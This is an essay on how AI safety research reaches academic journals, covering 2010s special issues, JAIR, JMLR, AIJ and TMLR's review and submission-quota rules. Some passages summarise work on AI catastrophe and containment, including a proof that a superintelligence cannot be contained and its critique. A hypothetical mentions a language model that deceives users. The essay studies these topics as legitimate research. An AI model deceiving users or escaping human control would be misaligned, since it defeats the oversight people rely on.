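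András Kornai drew on the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth to argue that an artificial agent with enough rationality and autonomy will necessarily come to understand what is moral, a position close to the one Bostrom had tried to rule out. Bostrom could accept this and still deny that the agent would act on that understanding, or that high intelligence requires this kind of rationality. To refute Bostrom, Kornai would have to show that skill at planning is enough to make an agent moral.

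Müller doubted whether rigorous work was possible on a technology whose form nobody knew, and warned that it might look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". He published the papers anyway because he thought cautious progress was better than none. He noticed that none of them used the word "singularity" for the future of AI, a term he considered discredited in academic circles except in Chalmers's paper and the debate that followed.

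JETAI was a minor journal. The contents page for its 2014 special issue gives a 2013 impact factor of 0.527, so its recent articles averaged about half a citation each that year. As of June 2015, the page listed no articles citing Müller's editorial, though editorials rarely attract many citations.

Omohundro's paper in JETAI was widely read. He posted a preprint in February 2013 (Omohundro, 2013, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*). The publisher later made the journal version free to read and sent out a press release about chess robots causing judgment day. Omohundro (2014) reported in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* that the paper had become the most downloaded in the journal's history.

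### A survey in a physics journal

Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* with Yampolskiy as an overview of the field for newcomers. MIRI released it as a technical report in July 2013. According to its LessWrong discussion page, "a great many" of the forum's users commented on earlier drafts, so the survey had a good deal of informal review before any journal received it.

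*Physica Scripta*, a physics journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, published Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey as an "Invited Comment". It received the manuscript in April 2014, accepted it in November and put it online in December, in a volume dated 2015. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out after Sotala and Yampolskiy had written the survey, and they explained in a footnote that the publication schedule had left them no time to take proper account of it.

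Sotala and Yampolskiy described two ways in which AGI could become a catastrophe. People might gradually hand over more work and decisions to AGIs until they could no longer replace them, or AGIs might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. In either case, AGIs could cause disaster merely by being indifferent to human survival. Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposed responses into actions by society, outside constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and designs that would make it safe from within. For the medium term they favoured regulation, confinement and "oracle" systems that only answer questions, among other ideas. For the long term they preferred systems that learn human values and systems built more like human minds.

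In 2015 the journal published a correction to 33 entries in the reference list, many of them web pages and blog posts. PhilArchive shows 12 citations of the survey, but it counts only works in its philosophy database, so the true number is probably much higher.

### Informatica in 2017

*Informatica*, a Slovenian computing journal, published the last of these issues in December 2017. In *Editor-in-Chief's Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"*, Gams (2017) says he found Yampolskiy with help from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Ryan Carey, Matthijs Maas and Nell Watson joined as guest editors over the following weeks. Gams was not fully convinced by the theme, and suggested that people might not need to worry so much about a machine that surpassed humans in everything.

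In *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"*, Carey, Maas and colleagues (2017) argued that the most important work on the subject would often have "no natural home" in any one discipline. They published seven papers in the issue. Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued that AI might cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and that this risk could be as serious and as probable as extinction. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay proposed studying the values that humans share with other mammals, so that an AI could start with some knowledge of human values and learn the rest from fewer examples. Another paper used a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller events combine into a disaster, to locate where Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about the risk.

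### The special issue as a way into academia

Special issues suited a new field because they removed some of the obstacles described earlier. An editor was unlikely to reject a paper on superintelligence as off-topic when that was the issue's theme, and a guest editor who knew the subject could find qualified reviewers. Researchers also got papers they could cite in academic work instead of relying on forum posts.

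Some of the journal issues led to more academic publishing. In 2016, Awret reprinted Chalmers's paper in a book based on the debate. Müller followed the JETAI issue with what he called the first edited volume on the risks of AI. He also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, which includes a section on superintelligence and the singularity.

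But the same few people appeared repeatedly as authors and editors. Yampolskiy wrote for four of the five journals, all except *Minds and Machines*, and Sotala for three. Müller edited two of the special issues. At least two of the nine papers in JETAI had authors who had helped organise the conference. *Informatica*'s contents page, *Vol. 41 No. 4* (2017), lists Yampolskiy both as a guest editor and as a co-author of the fault-tree paper. Neither Gams nor the guest editors said in their introductions who had handled that paper or how many others they had rejected. Yampolskiy and Duettmann later edited another special issue on superintelligence for a different publisher.

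The overlap makes acceptance weaker evidence of quality, because reviewers who share an author's assumptions are less likely to question them. Müller's double-blind review gave some protection against favouritism, but not against shared assumptions. *Informatica* required at least two referees from outside the author's country to accept each paper, which would not have helped much either, since this small community was already international. The overlap does not mean that the papers were bad, however, and in 2014 it would have been hard to find many qualified reviewers outside this group.

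Printing critics alongside believers was the better protection, because it showed readers objections that a friendly referee might not have raised. Awret included seven wholehearted sceptics, and Müller included Dreyfus.

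## What safety work have the established AI journals carried?

Most of the special issues of 2010 to 2017 appeared in philosophy journals and minor computing journals. The field's established journals have also published safety work, though few of these papers are experiments on current models. The four most important journals here are the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), JMLR, *Artificial Intelligence* (AIJ) and *ACM Computing Surveys*.

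### Getting a paper into JAIR

JAIR covers all areas of AI and is free for authors and readers. It accepts full-length articles, short research notes, surveys, and papers for "special tracks", its equivalent of special issues.

In 2025, a submission to JAIR had a 10.6% chance of eventual acceptance, or 56.3% if it passed the editors' first check, according to the journal's *Transparent Publishing* (2026). These figures imply that the editors rejected about four in five submissions without sending them to reviewers.

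Some of JAIR's grounds for rejection make it a difficult place to publish new kinds of safety research. Authors have to name the JAIR articles closest to their own, and JAIR warns that it will probably reject a paper without review if it has little similarity to anything the journal has published. Authors who find no close match may instead name an article with a similar structure, but a paper on a new alignment problem still starts at a disadvantage. Authors also can't easily use JAIR as a fallback after a NeurIPS rejection, because the editors tend to reject papers that have failed at a conference unless the authors have greatly improved them.

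JAIR aims to decide within 8 to 12 weeks, but in 2025 the first decision on a reviewed paper took about 20 weeks on average. Editors reject a paper that needs major revisions and, if it looks promising, encourage the authors to resubmit it. They may resubmit only once, and about two-thirds of these resubmissions succeed. If the authors take six weeks to revise, the whole process lasts almost ten months.

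### A proof about containing superintelligence

JAIR's best-known safety paper is probably *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). This short paper uses computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve at all, to prove that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program a superintelligent machine might have, whether running it would harm people.

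The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

A perfect harm checker, one that always finishes and always gives the right answer, cannot exist. For any program T and input I, one can write a second program, which Alfonseca and colleagues call HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm then runs a routine that is certain to harm people, so it causes harm exactly when T finishes on I. Applying a perfect harm checker to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes, which would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible.

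To extend the proof from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input, and that it could perform at least one harmful action. They call a machine containable if some control method stops it whenever it would cause harm and lets it run otherwise. Under these assumptions, no general method can do this.

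Newspapers reported the result widely, often as proof that nobody could build a safe superintelligence. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) disagreed. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) pointed out that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, whereas engineers need to know about the program they have written. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Researchers have also proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, meet their specifications. CSER compared this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

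CSER also rejected the assumption about superintelligence. It argued that people can follow the steps of any program with pencil and paper but don't choose programs at random, and that a machine that did so would hardly count as superintelligent. Designers could also build a system that never runs arbitrary programs. CSER added that the core of the argument was not new, since Henry Rice had proved in 1953 that no general procedure can detect any nontrivial property of what programs do.

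The definition of containment requires the control method to allow every harmless run as well as stop every harmful one. The theorem therefore also leaves open a more cautious method that runs only programs it has proved harmless, although this would block many harmless programs too.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accepted that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, works for restricted programs such as train scheduling systems. But they thought that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the whole world and could not be restricted in this way. The disagreement is therefore about whether a superintelligence could be useful without being able to run arbitrary programs. The theorem cannot settle this because it assumes an answer.

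Alfonseca and colleagues also conceded that approximate checking is possible, and that in the best case its error rate could be made arbitrarily small but never zero. This conclusion is much weaker than their title suggests, yet the title did not change during review.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* appeared as a seven-page preprint in July 2016. JAIR lists its submission date as June 2020 and published the 12-page article in January 2021, in its special track on AI and Society. The journal was therefore responsible for little of the four and a half years between preprint and publication.

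### The surveys of AI researchers

JAIR has also published the most widely quoted surveys of what AI researchers expect from their field. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led the first in 2016, and JAIR published it in 2018 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the preprint was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

The latest one in the journal, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), reports answers from 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023, who had published in the previous year at one of five leading conferences or in JMLR. The team's 2022 survey had 738 participants, from NeurIPS and ICML only.

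Grace and colleagues asked participants when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not whether anyone would use the machines. Each person gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

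They also asked participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table compares the main results with those of the earlier surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
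| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being better at every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Participants' estimates varied widely around the median of 5%. In 2023, 38% of participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, between 41% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. Many of the same people were among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

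The forecasts of dates are much less reliable than the sample size suggests. The dates for machines beating people at every task and for machines being able to do every occupation are almost 70 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks and the two should therefore arrive at about the same time. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Participants who named the year for a given probability gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while for those who gave the probability by a given year, the figure was 34 years.

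Grace and colleagues also warned that AI experts are not experts in forecasting. They checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, although such a check can use only characteristics that are also known for non-respondents. The survey is good evidence that worry about extinction extends well beyond a few prominent researchers, but weak evidence about when any milestone will arrive.

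JAIR published the survey in October 2025, two years after the participants had answered and 21 months after the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Tom Adamczewski had already published a new analysis of the data in December 2024, with code that anyone could run. AI Impacts announced his analysis in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts had also run another survey in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Grace and colleagues updated the discussion for the journal, noting, for example, that the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

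### Long theory papers in JMLR

JMLR, which began as a free alternative to *Machine Learning*, mostly publishes long mathematical papers, along with short descriptions of open-source software. JMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the average time to a decision as about three months, whereas its founders promised reviews in six weeks. The journal's statistics page counts only papers that went to reviewers, so quick desk rejections don't lower the average. But the decision may be an invitation to revise, in which case acceptance takes longer.

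JMLR's Volume 26 (2025) contains 269 papers. None has "AI safety" in its title, and the only title containing "alignment" refers to the weights of neurons lining up early in training. Several papers are still useful for safety. One 59-page paper studies how to certify that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. Another analyses the mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training language models on people's preferences.

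The most directly relevant paper is *Causal Abstraction*, a 64-page work by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues on the foundations of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this area try to work out which algorithm a neural network has learned. They might claim, for instance, that a group of neurons stores the sum of the first two numbers in an addition problem. Showing that the neurons' activity rises and falls with that sum isn't enough, because the network might not use this activity to produce its answer.

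Geiger and colleagues set out the conditions under which a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated network. Roughly, changing a step in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Suppose the network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two and then the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. To test the algorithm, researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the activity of the neurons that supposedly store the first sum, which is now 9. They then run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace those neurons' activity with the recorded values. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the output should be 12, the sum of 9 and 3.

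Researchers repeat this test, called an interchange intervention, with many pairs of inputs. If the network gives the predicted answer every time, the algorithm describes the network faithfully on those inputs. The theory also allows for degrees of faithfulness, as when the prediction is right nine times out of ten. Geiger and colleagues also showed that many existing interpretability methods, including activation patching and sparse autoencoders, can be described in the same terms. This lets researchers see what each method assumes and compare results that had seemed unrelated.

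The theory sets no limit on how complicated the match between algorithm and network may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without such a limit, researchers can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Passing the test then means very little. Researchers therefore also need to assume something about how networks store information, such as the common assumption that storage is linear, and the test is only as reliable as that assumption.

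A journal suits a paper with 64 pages of definitions and proofs because a conference reviewer has only a few weeks to check it and may read only the first ten pages. The first version of *Causal Abstraction* appeared on arXiv in January 2023, so interpretability researchers could use the work for about two years before JMLR published it.

The same volume has a 75-page paper by Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher known for highly mathematical work on how agents should reason. Kosoy studied an agent that repeatedly chooses between options without being able to learn the exact odds of each, and proved a limit on how much it loses compared with the best cautious strategy. Kosoy's wider aim is a theory of agents that could support proofs about alignment. Such work is easier to get through a general journal because reviewers can judge the theorem without accepting that aim.

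### Frameworks and positions in *Artificial Intelligence*

AIJ is a general AI journal published by Elsevier. Its *Call for Papers* lists "ethical AI" among its subjects, and it accepts ordinary articles, position papers and reviews of research fields. It welcomes new ways of looking at a problem, but authors must demonstrate their value. A copy of the publisher's page gives an average of 172 days from submission to a decision after review, and 389 days to acceptance.

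Some of its safety papers offer formal definitions, as JMLR's do. *Discovering Agents* (2023), by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposes a test for whether a system is an agent. It defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. An ordinary thermostat, taken on its own, fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room even if somebody had rewired the heater to cool the room. The definition matters for safety because many arguments about dangerous AI, including Bostrom's about instrumental goals, apply only to agents. The journal published the paper about a year after the preprint appeared.

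### The alignment survey that took two years

*ACM Computing Surveys* has a narrower purpose, which is to publish surveys and tutorials that are useful to many readers. Its *Information and guidelines for reviewers* rules out papers devoted mainly to new technical results. ACM normally requires at least three reviews before an editor accepts a paper. The journal doesn't publish a typical review time, according to Manusights' commercial *ACM Computing Surveys Submission Guide*.

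*ACM Computing Surveys* published *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey* in October 2025. Ji, Qiu and colleagues, a large team led from Peking University, had posted it on arXiv in October 2023 as *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*. They organised the field around four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They also separated "forward alignment" (training a system to be aligned) from "backward alignment" (checking that it is aligned and governing its use).

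The journal version has a new title, but the largest change is probably the length. The preprint was roughly a hundred pages long. According to Manusights, the journal limits long surveys to 35 pages, including references, so Ji and colleagues had to condense the text heavily. A newcomer may well prefer the shorter version, but anyone looking for a particular method or reference will find more in the preprint.

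A two-year delay harms a survey more than a proof, because people read a survey to find out where a field stands, whereas Kosoy's theorem will still be true in ten years. Ji and colleagues reduced the problem by revising the preprint several times while they waited, so arXiv readers got the updates first.

### Which safety papers fit

The journals have published so many proofs, definitions and surveys because their rules suit work that can be long and usually stays useful for years. Authors can also send JAIR a longer version of a short conference paper they have already published, with new proofs, experiments or analysis.

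Experiments on current models fit JAIR less well because it usually rejects papers that apply known techniques without offering a new method or insight of wide interest. A team that runs standard tests on a new language model and finds that it deceives users may have an important result, but the method is not new. An experiment has a better chance of acceptance if it introduces a method that other researchers can use on later models.

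Speculative arguments are also hard to publish. JAIR expects authors to support every claim with evidence or theoretical analysis. Alfonseca and colleagues could do this because they had a theorem. An essay on what a superintelligence might want would have a better chance as a position paper in AIJ or in a philosophy journal.

JAIR's recent themed collections have not been about safety, though such collections could make room for this work, as special issues did in the 2010s. Its special tracks include one on AI and society and one on fairness and bias. The track it opened in 2026, *Challenges in Pretraining*, covers the first and largest stage of training a language model and excludes papers that rely mainly on standard methods or established benchmarks. Formal safety work can still appear as a regular submission, such as a paper in JAIR's September 2026 issue on building neural networks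 with certified behaviour.

Recent collections on safety have appeared elsewhere. *AI and Ethics*, a Springer journal, invited papers on the ethics, safety and governance of AI agents until the end of May 2026, according to ISPR's *Call* (2026). The largest collection came from AAAI, a major general AI conference, which held a special track on AI alignment in 2025 and published the papers in a 586-page volume.

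For its 2026 meeting, AAAI invited researchers to apply to present papers they had already published in AIJ, JAIR, JMLR and several other journals, provided that no other conference had featured the papers in its journal track. A theorist can therefore have a long proof checked at a journal and still apply to give a talk about it.

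## How does Transactions on Machine Learning Research review safety papers?

TMLR invites papers that run known tests on current models, which JAIR tends to turn away. In its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, TMLR asks for studies that apply existing techniques and show their strengths and weaknesses, new ways of measuring performance, replications of published results, and surveys. The subject must be learning, in machines or in brains, so an essay on what a superintelligence might want would probably be out of scope.

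TMLR also refuses results that the authors have already published at an archival venue. This rules out extended versions of conference papers, which JAIR and JMLR accept. A safety team therefore has to choose between NeurIPS and TMLR for each set of results.

### From submission to decision

Authors upload an anonymous manuscript to OpenReview, the website ICLR also uses for reviewing, and recommend an action editor. The editors-in-chief assign one within a week. The action editor can see who wrote the paper, but the reviewers cannot.

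The action editor then has a week to check that the paper is suitable, and can desk-reject it for reasons such as poor quality, the wrong format or a topic outside the journal's scope. The editor can also desk-reject a paper because TMLR has too few reviewers who know the subject, which could affect unusual alignment work. Desk-rejected papers never become public.

A paper that passes this check appears on OpenReview without its authors' names, and the action editor assigns at least three reviewers. Anyone else can volunteer to review it, but the action editor decides whether to accept the offer. Alignment specialists can therefore offer to review papers in their area even if no conference has recruited them. In its guidelines for action editors, TMLR warns against volunteers whose OpenReview profiles are incomplete or backed only by an unrecognizable personal email address. This may exclude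 some independent researchers who have no university or company address.

Reviewers get two weeks for a paper with up to 12 pages of main text and four weeks for a longer one. Authors can read each review as soon as it arrives. The other reviewers and the public must wait until all three are in, so that the first review does not influence the rest. Reviewers give no score or recommendation yet. According to TMLR's FAQ, this helps them keep an open mind while they talk to the authors.

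The discussion lasts two to four weeks. Authors can answer the reviewers and upload new versions as often as they like, and members of the public can comment under their own names. The reviewers then send their recommendations to the action editor, who should decide within another week.

The action editor can accept the paper, accept it with minor revisions or reject it. If it needs major changes, the action editor rejects it and indicates whether a heavily revised version would be welcome. The authors then have to submit that version as a new paper, link to the old submission and describe what they changed. The action editor may ask the same reviewers to read it again, so the review doesn't have to start over as it usually does after a conference rejection.

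Accepted papers include a link to their reviews. Rejected and withdrawn papers also stay on OpenReview, with any reviews they received but without the authors' names. Authors may reveal their names after a rejection, but then they can't submit a revised version.

When a paper describes potentially harmful work, such as a new way to make a language model give dangerous instructions, TMLR requires it to discuss the risks and how to reduce them. The action editor can bring in a reviewer with expertise in ethics or refer the paper to the editors-in-chief. But the manuscript becomes public when the reviewers receive it, so a reviewer who objects to publishing an attack may be too late. This often makes little difference because a preprint is already online.

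### The two questions that decide acceptance

The action editor's decision depends on whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims, and on whether some of TMLR's readers would be interested in the findings and the paper explains them clearly. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* explain both criteria at some length.

TMLR gives the most weight to evidence when it reviews a paper. If a paper's claims go further than its evidence, the authors can either run more experiments or narrow the claims. The second option helps researchers who cannot afford to train a large model. Roosendaal and colleagues described peer review as a negotiation over the size of a claim, and TMLR's rules explicitly allow for that negotiation.

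TMLR deliberately sets a low standard for interest. A paper meets that standard if some researchers in the area could learn something from it, and a reviewer who is unsure should assume they could. TMLR avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel". Reviewers may not reject a paper because its method is not new enough or because it fails to beat the best score on a benchmark.

The editors exclude these judgments because they consider them subjective and want to make room for topics that, in the words of TMLR's home page, "may not yet be accepted in mainstream venues" but could become important. Alignment was such a topic ten years ago. The policy also helps safety researchers who have negative results. If a team shows carefully that a popular method for detecting deception fails on a new kind of model, a conference reviewer may complain that the paper offers no better method, but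 TMLR does not treat that as a reason to reject it.

A paper can still fail on interest. TMLR gives the example of a class report that reruns a published paper's experiments. If the students draw no wider lessons, few other people will learn anything from it. A systematic study of whether the published method also works elsewhere would pass. The policies also rule out papers that wrongly claim to be new and papers that merely repeat something others have already reproduced.

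TMLR's criteria now refer to "human" readers. A paper can fail if it is so unclear that people can't work out what problem it addresses or how the experiments were set up. TMLR considers papers generated by current AI systems with little or no human involvement unlikely to pass. Authors may use language models as tools, but they are responsible for everything in the paper.

### How TMLR marks important papers

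TMLR's editors judge importance separately from acceptance, by adding public labels called certifications to accepted papers. An action editor can nominate a paper for a Featured Certification, and at least one editor-in-chief has to approve it. The paper should be good enough that a leading conference would probably have chosen it for a talk or a spotlight, not just a poster. Survey Certifications go to exceptionally good surveys, and Reproducibility Certifications go to replications that add substantial analysis of their own.

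The highest award is the Outstanding Certification, which TMLR compares to a best-paper award at a leading conference. All the editors-in-chief must agree on it, and they may wait a year or more after publication, when they can see how other researchers have responded to the paper. In July 2023, the first went to *A Generalist Agent*, in which DeepMind trained a single network to play games, describe images and control a robot arm.

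The Expert Certification shows that one of a paper's authors is among TMLR's most highly rated reviewers. It rewards reviewing and is not a judgment of the paper.

Few TMLR papers receive these certifications. The journal published 908 papers in 2024 and awarded 28 Survey, 22 Reproducibility and 33 Featured Certifications, according to the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). It awarded 22 Featured Certifications the year before.

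Since October 2025 TMLR has also awarded a Journal-to-Conference (J2C) Certification, which lets authors present their paper at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. The three conferences created a joint Journal-to-Conference track in 2022, at first only for JMLR papers. ICLR separately invited Featured and Outstanding TMLR papers to its 2024 meeting. For 2025, ICLR planned to invite about 100 TMLR papers, including some without a certification, but selected 75. TMLR then joined the three-conference track.

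TMLR decides whether to award the new certification by asking the reviewers and the action editor whether the paper would suit the track. Featured and Outstanding papers also qualify. Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray write in *The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track* that the conferences don't review the papers again. They check only that a paper is eligible and accept every request until they run out of places. Each paper usually gets a poster but does not appear in the proceedings, since the journal has already published it.

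The three conferences each offered 150 places in 2026, for a total of 450. JMLR and TMLR together published about 1,700 papers in 2025, so most of those papers could not have had a place even if all had been eligible.

In Barak's hybrid, described earlier, a conference would have chosen papers of broad interest and a journal would have checked them afterwards. The joint track reverses this order. A safety paper can go through several rounds of revision before its authors present a poster at NeurIPS, and the conference committee cannot reject it as unfashionable. But the authors may have to wait, because they can request a place only once the final version is online.

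### How fast TMLR works and how much it accepts

TMLR aims to decide on shorter papers in about nine weeks. In 2024 it took a median of 97 days, or almost 14 weeks, six days longer than the year before. Papers over 12 pages took 113 days. Cho and colleagues give figures of 126 days for NeurIPS 2024 and over 200 for JMLR, although the JMLR figure dates from 2021 and JMLR papers are usually much longer.

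TMLR's time advantage over NeurIPS is larger than 29 days for many authors. Someone who finishes a paper just after the NeurIPS deadline has to wait months for the next big conference, and three-quarters of NeurIPS submissions fail and have to start again. In 2024, TMLR accepted 69% of the papers it decided on after review, or 51% if withdrawn and desk-rejected papers are counted. Both rates were about the same as in 2023.

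The journal's output grew from 550 papers in 2023 to 908 in 2024, and ML Anthology's *TMLR 2025*, an online index, lists 1,432 for 2025.

In *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, Stanford researcher Zachary Robertson (2026) collected the public timestamps of all 4,865 TMLR submissions with at least three reviews and a decision. TMLR tells authors that reviewers will make their recommendations within four weeks of the third review, and it asks action editors to decide a week later. A decision should therefore come within 35 days of the third review.

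The median wait was 45 days. 82.5% of papers waited longer than 35 days, and one in ten waited more than 72. The median was about 42 days in 2022 and has been 45 or 46 since 2023. Another 571 papers had three reviews but no decision yet. Many of these were slow cases, so the true median is probably a little higher.

TMLR lets an action editor take more time if the authors and reviewers are still talking, so some of the delay may come from useful discussion. Robertson concluded that the extra time is pure delay, because TMLR rejected nearly the same share of papers that waited 15 to 35 days (27%) as of those that waited 75 to 100 (30.5%). This is plausible but doesn't quite follow, since longer discussion might improve the papers TMLR accepts without changing how many it accepts. To find out, someone would have to compare the first and final versions of slow and fast papers, which OpenReview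 makes possible.

More of the delay seems to come before the discussion starts. If everyone met their deadlines, a short paper would have its three reviews about four weeks after submission. Subtracting Robertson's 45 days from the overall median of 97 leaves about 52 days, or more than seven weeks. The estimate is rough because the two medians cover different sets of papers, but it fits the TMLR action editors' frequent complaints in 2024 that they could not find responsive reviewers.

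### The surge of 2026

When the journal launched, Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle (2022) said in *TMLR is now accepting submissions* that their 150 action editors and 1,500 reviewers could handle 150 papers a month. If more arrived, they planned to close submissions temporarily rather than give anyone more work or make authors wait longer. They also said they might have to limit how many papers each author could submit.

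By 2024 TMLR was receiving about 150 papers a month. The editors more than doubled the number of action editors that year, from 202 to 418, but the pool of reviewers shrank slightly to 2,026.

Submissions then rose sharply. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a 2026 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman reported that TMLR had gone from receiving 500 submissions about every 60 days to 500 every 19 days. She connected the general rise in submissions to AI, which has made papers much easier to produce.

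At that rate TMLR would get about 9,600 papers a year. With three reviewers each, those papers would need nearly 29,000 reviews. By default TMLR asks each reviewer for at most six reviews a year, so a pool as large as the one in 2024 could supply about 12,000. Desk rejections would reduce the number of reviews needed, but action editors would still have to read the papers before rejecting them.

Hullman also described what researchers call a "review death spiral". Overworked reviewers make more mistakes, which encourages authors to submit weak papers and hope to get lucky, and this adds to the reviewers' work. TMLR responded by limiting submissions, as its founders had foreseen. Under a limit, an author who submits a weak paper may not be able to submit a good one.

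### How the author quota works

At TMLR, a paper with more authors counts less toward each author's submission limit, whereas most submission limits count every paper the same.

The rule comes from Nihar Shah, a TMLR editor-in-chief and computer scientist who studies peer review at Carnegie Mellon University. In *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, Shah (2026) argues that a simple cap, such as the VLDB database conference's limit of twelve papers per author per year, is unfair to people in large collaborations, because each is responsible for only a share of the reviewing that a paper requires. A senior researcher who reaches the cap can also prevent junior co-authors from submitting.

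Dividing the cost of a paper equally among its authors would create a different problem, because someone who writes alone could submit ten times as many papers for the same cost by adding nine names to each.

Shah looked for a cost between these two. The organizers of a journal or conference choose how many papers a year someone may submit if they always work alone, called N_1, and how many if all their papers have some larger number of authors. TMLR chose N_1 = 2 for solo papers and N_9 = 9 for papers with nine authors. Each author starts the year with a budget of 2. With TMLR's numbers, a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

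1 / (1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + ... + 1/a^p).

The exponent p controls how fast the amount of each author's budget that a paper uses falls as the number of authors grows. At p = 0 the amount is an equal share, and at larger values it falls more slowly. TMLR's value, about 0.54, comes from setting the sum for nine authors to 9/2, or 4.5, so that nine such papers use up the budget exactly.

For a paper with four authors, the sum is 1 + 0.69 + 0.55 + 0.47, or about 2.72, so the paper counts as 1 divided by 2.72, or about 0.37, against the budget. Five such papers use 1.84, which leaves too little for a sixth. The table lists the results for other numbers of authors. Reviewers and action editors get twice the budget.

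| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Papers a year for reviewers and action editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 18 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 20 | 41 |

Few alignment researchers write more than five papers a year for one journal, so most will never reach the limit. It is most likely to affect independent researchers who work alone. They can submit two papers a year, so a desk rejection uses half their quota. Shah suggests a journal could restore some of the quota to authors whose papers it accepts, but TMLR counts every submission toward the limit.

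The rule can also delay very large collaborations, because every author needs enough budget left. A paper with forty authors counts as only 0.10 against each author's budget. Someone who has already submitted five papers with four authors each can still join it, but someone who has submitted two solo papers cannot. The other 39 could not leave that person out, since TMLR requires authors to list everyone who made a substantial contribution, helped to write the paper and takes responsibility for it. The group would have to wait until the next year to submit.

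Shah designed the original version of the rule, with p = 1, so that authors could not gain by adding names. Following earlier research on how people share credit, he assumed that the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets 1 / (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*a*) of the credit. With p = 1, the amount a paper counts against an author falls exactly as fast as the lead author's credit, so someone who adds names can submit more papers but gets no more credit in total.

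TMLR gave up some of this protection by allowing nine papers with nine authors. With p = 1 and the same budget, the limit would have been five. At TMLR's settings, a lead author who submits two solo papers gets 2 units of credit. If the same person submits nine papers with eight added names on each, they get 0.35 units per paper, or about 3.2 in total. Adding names therefore increases a lead author's total credit if they have nine papers to submit.

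However, each paper also uses the budgets of the eight other authors, who have none left after nine papers either. Nine people can submit 18 solo papers a year between them, but only nine papers if all of them sign every one. Padding an author list therefore has little drawback only if the added people have no other plans to publish in TMLR. Two authors also cannot save budget by adding each other to their solo papers, because each would use 1.18 on the two papers instead of 1 on their own.

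### What safety researchers publish there

Some of the best-known safety papers in TMLR are research agendas with dozens of authors. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) sets out 18 problems in understanding language models, training and deploying them, and dealing with their effects on society, and breaks these into more than 200 research questions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) is a similar agenda that covers the technical tools governments would need to regulate AI, such as ways to verify what a developer has trained without seeing its secrets.

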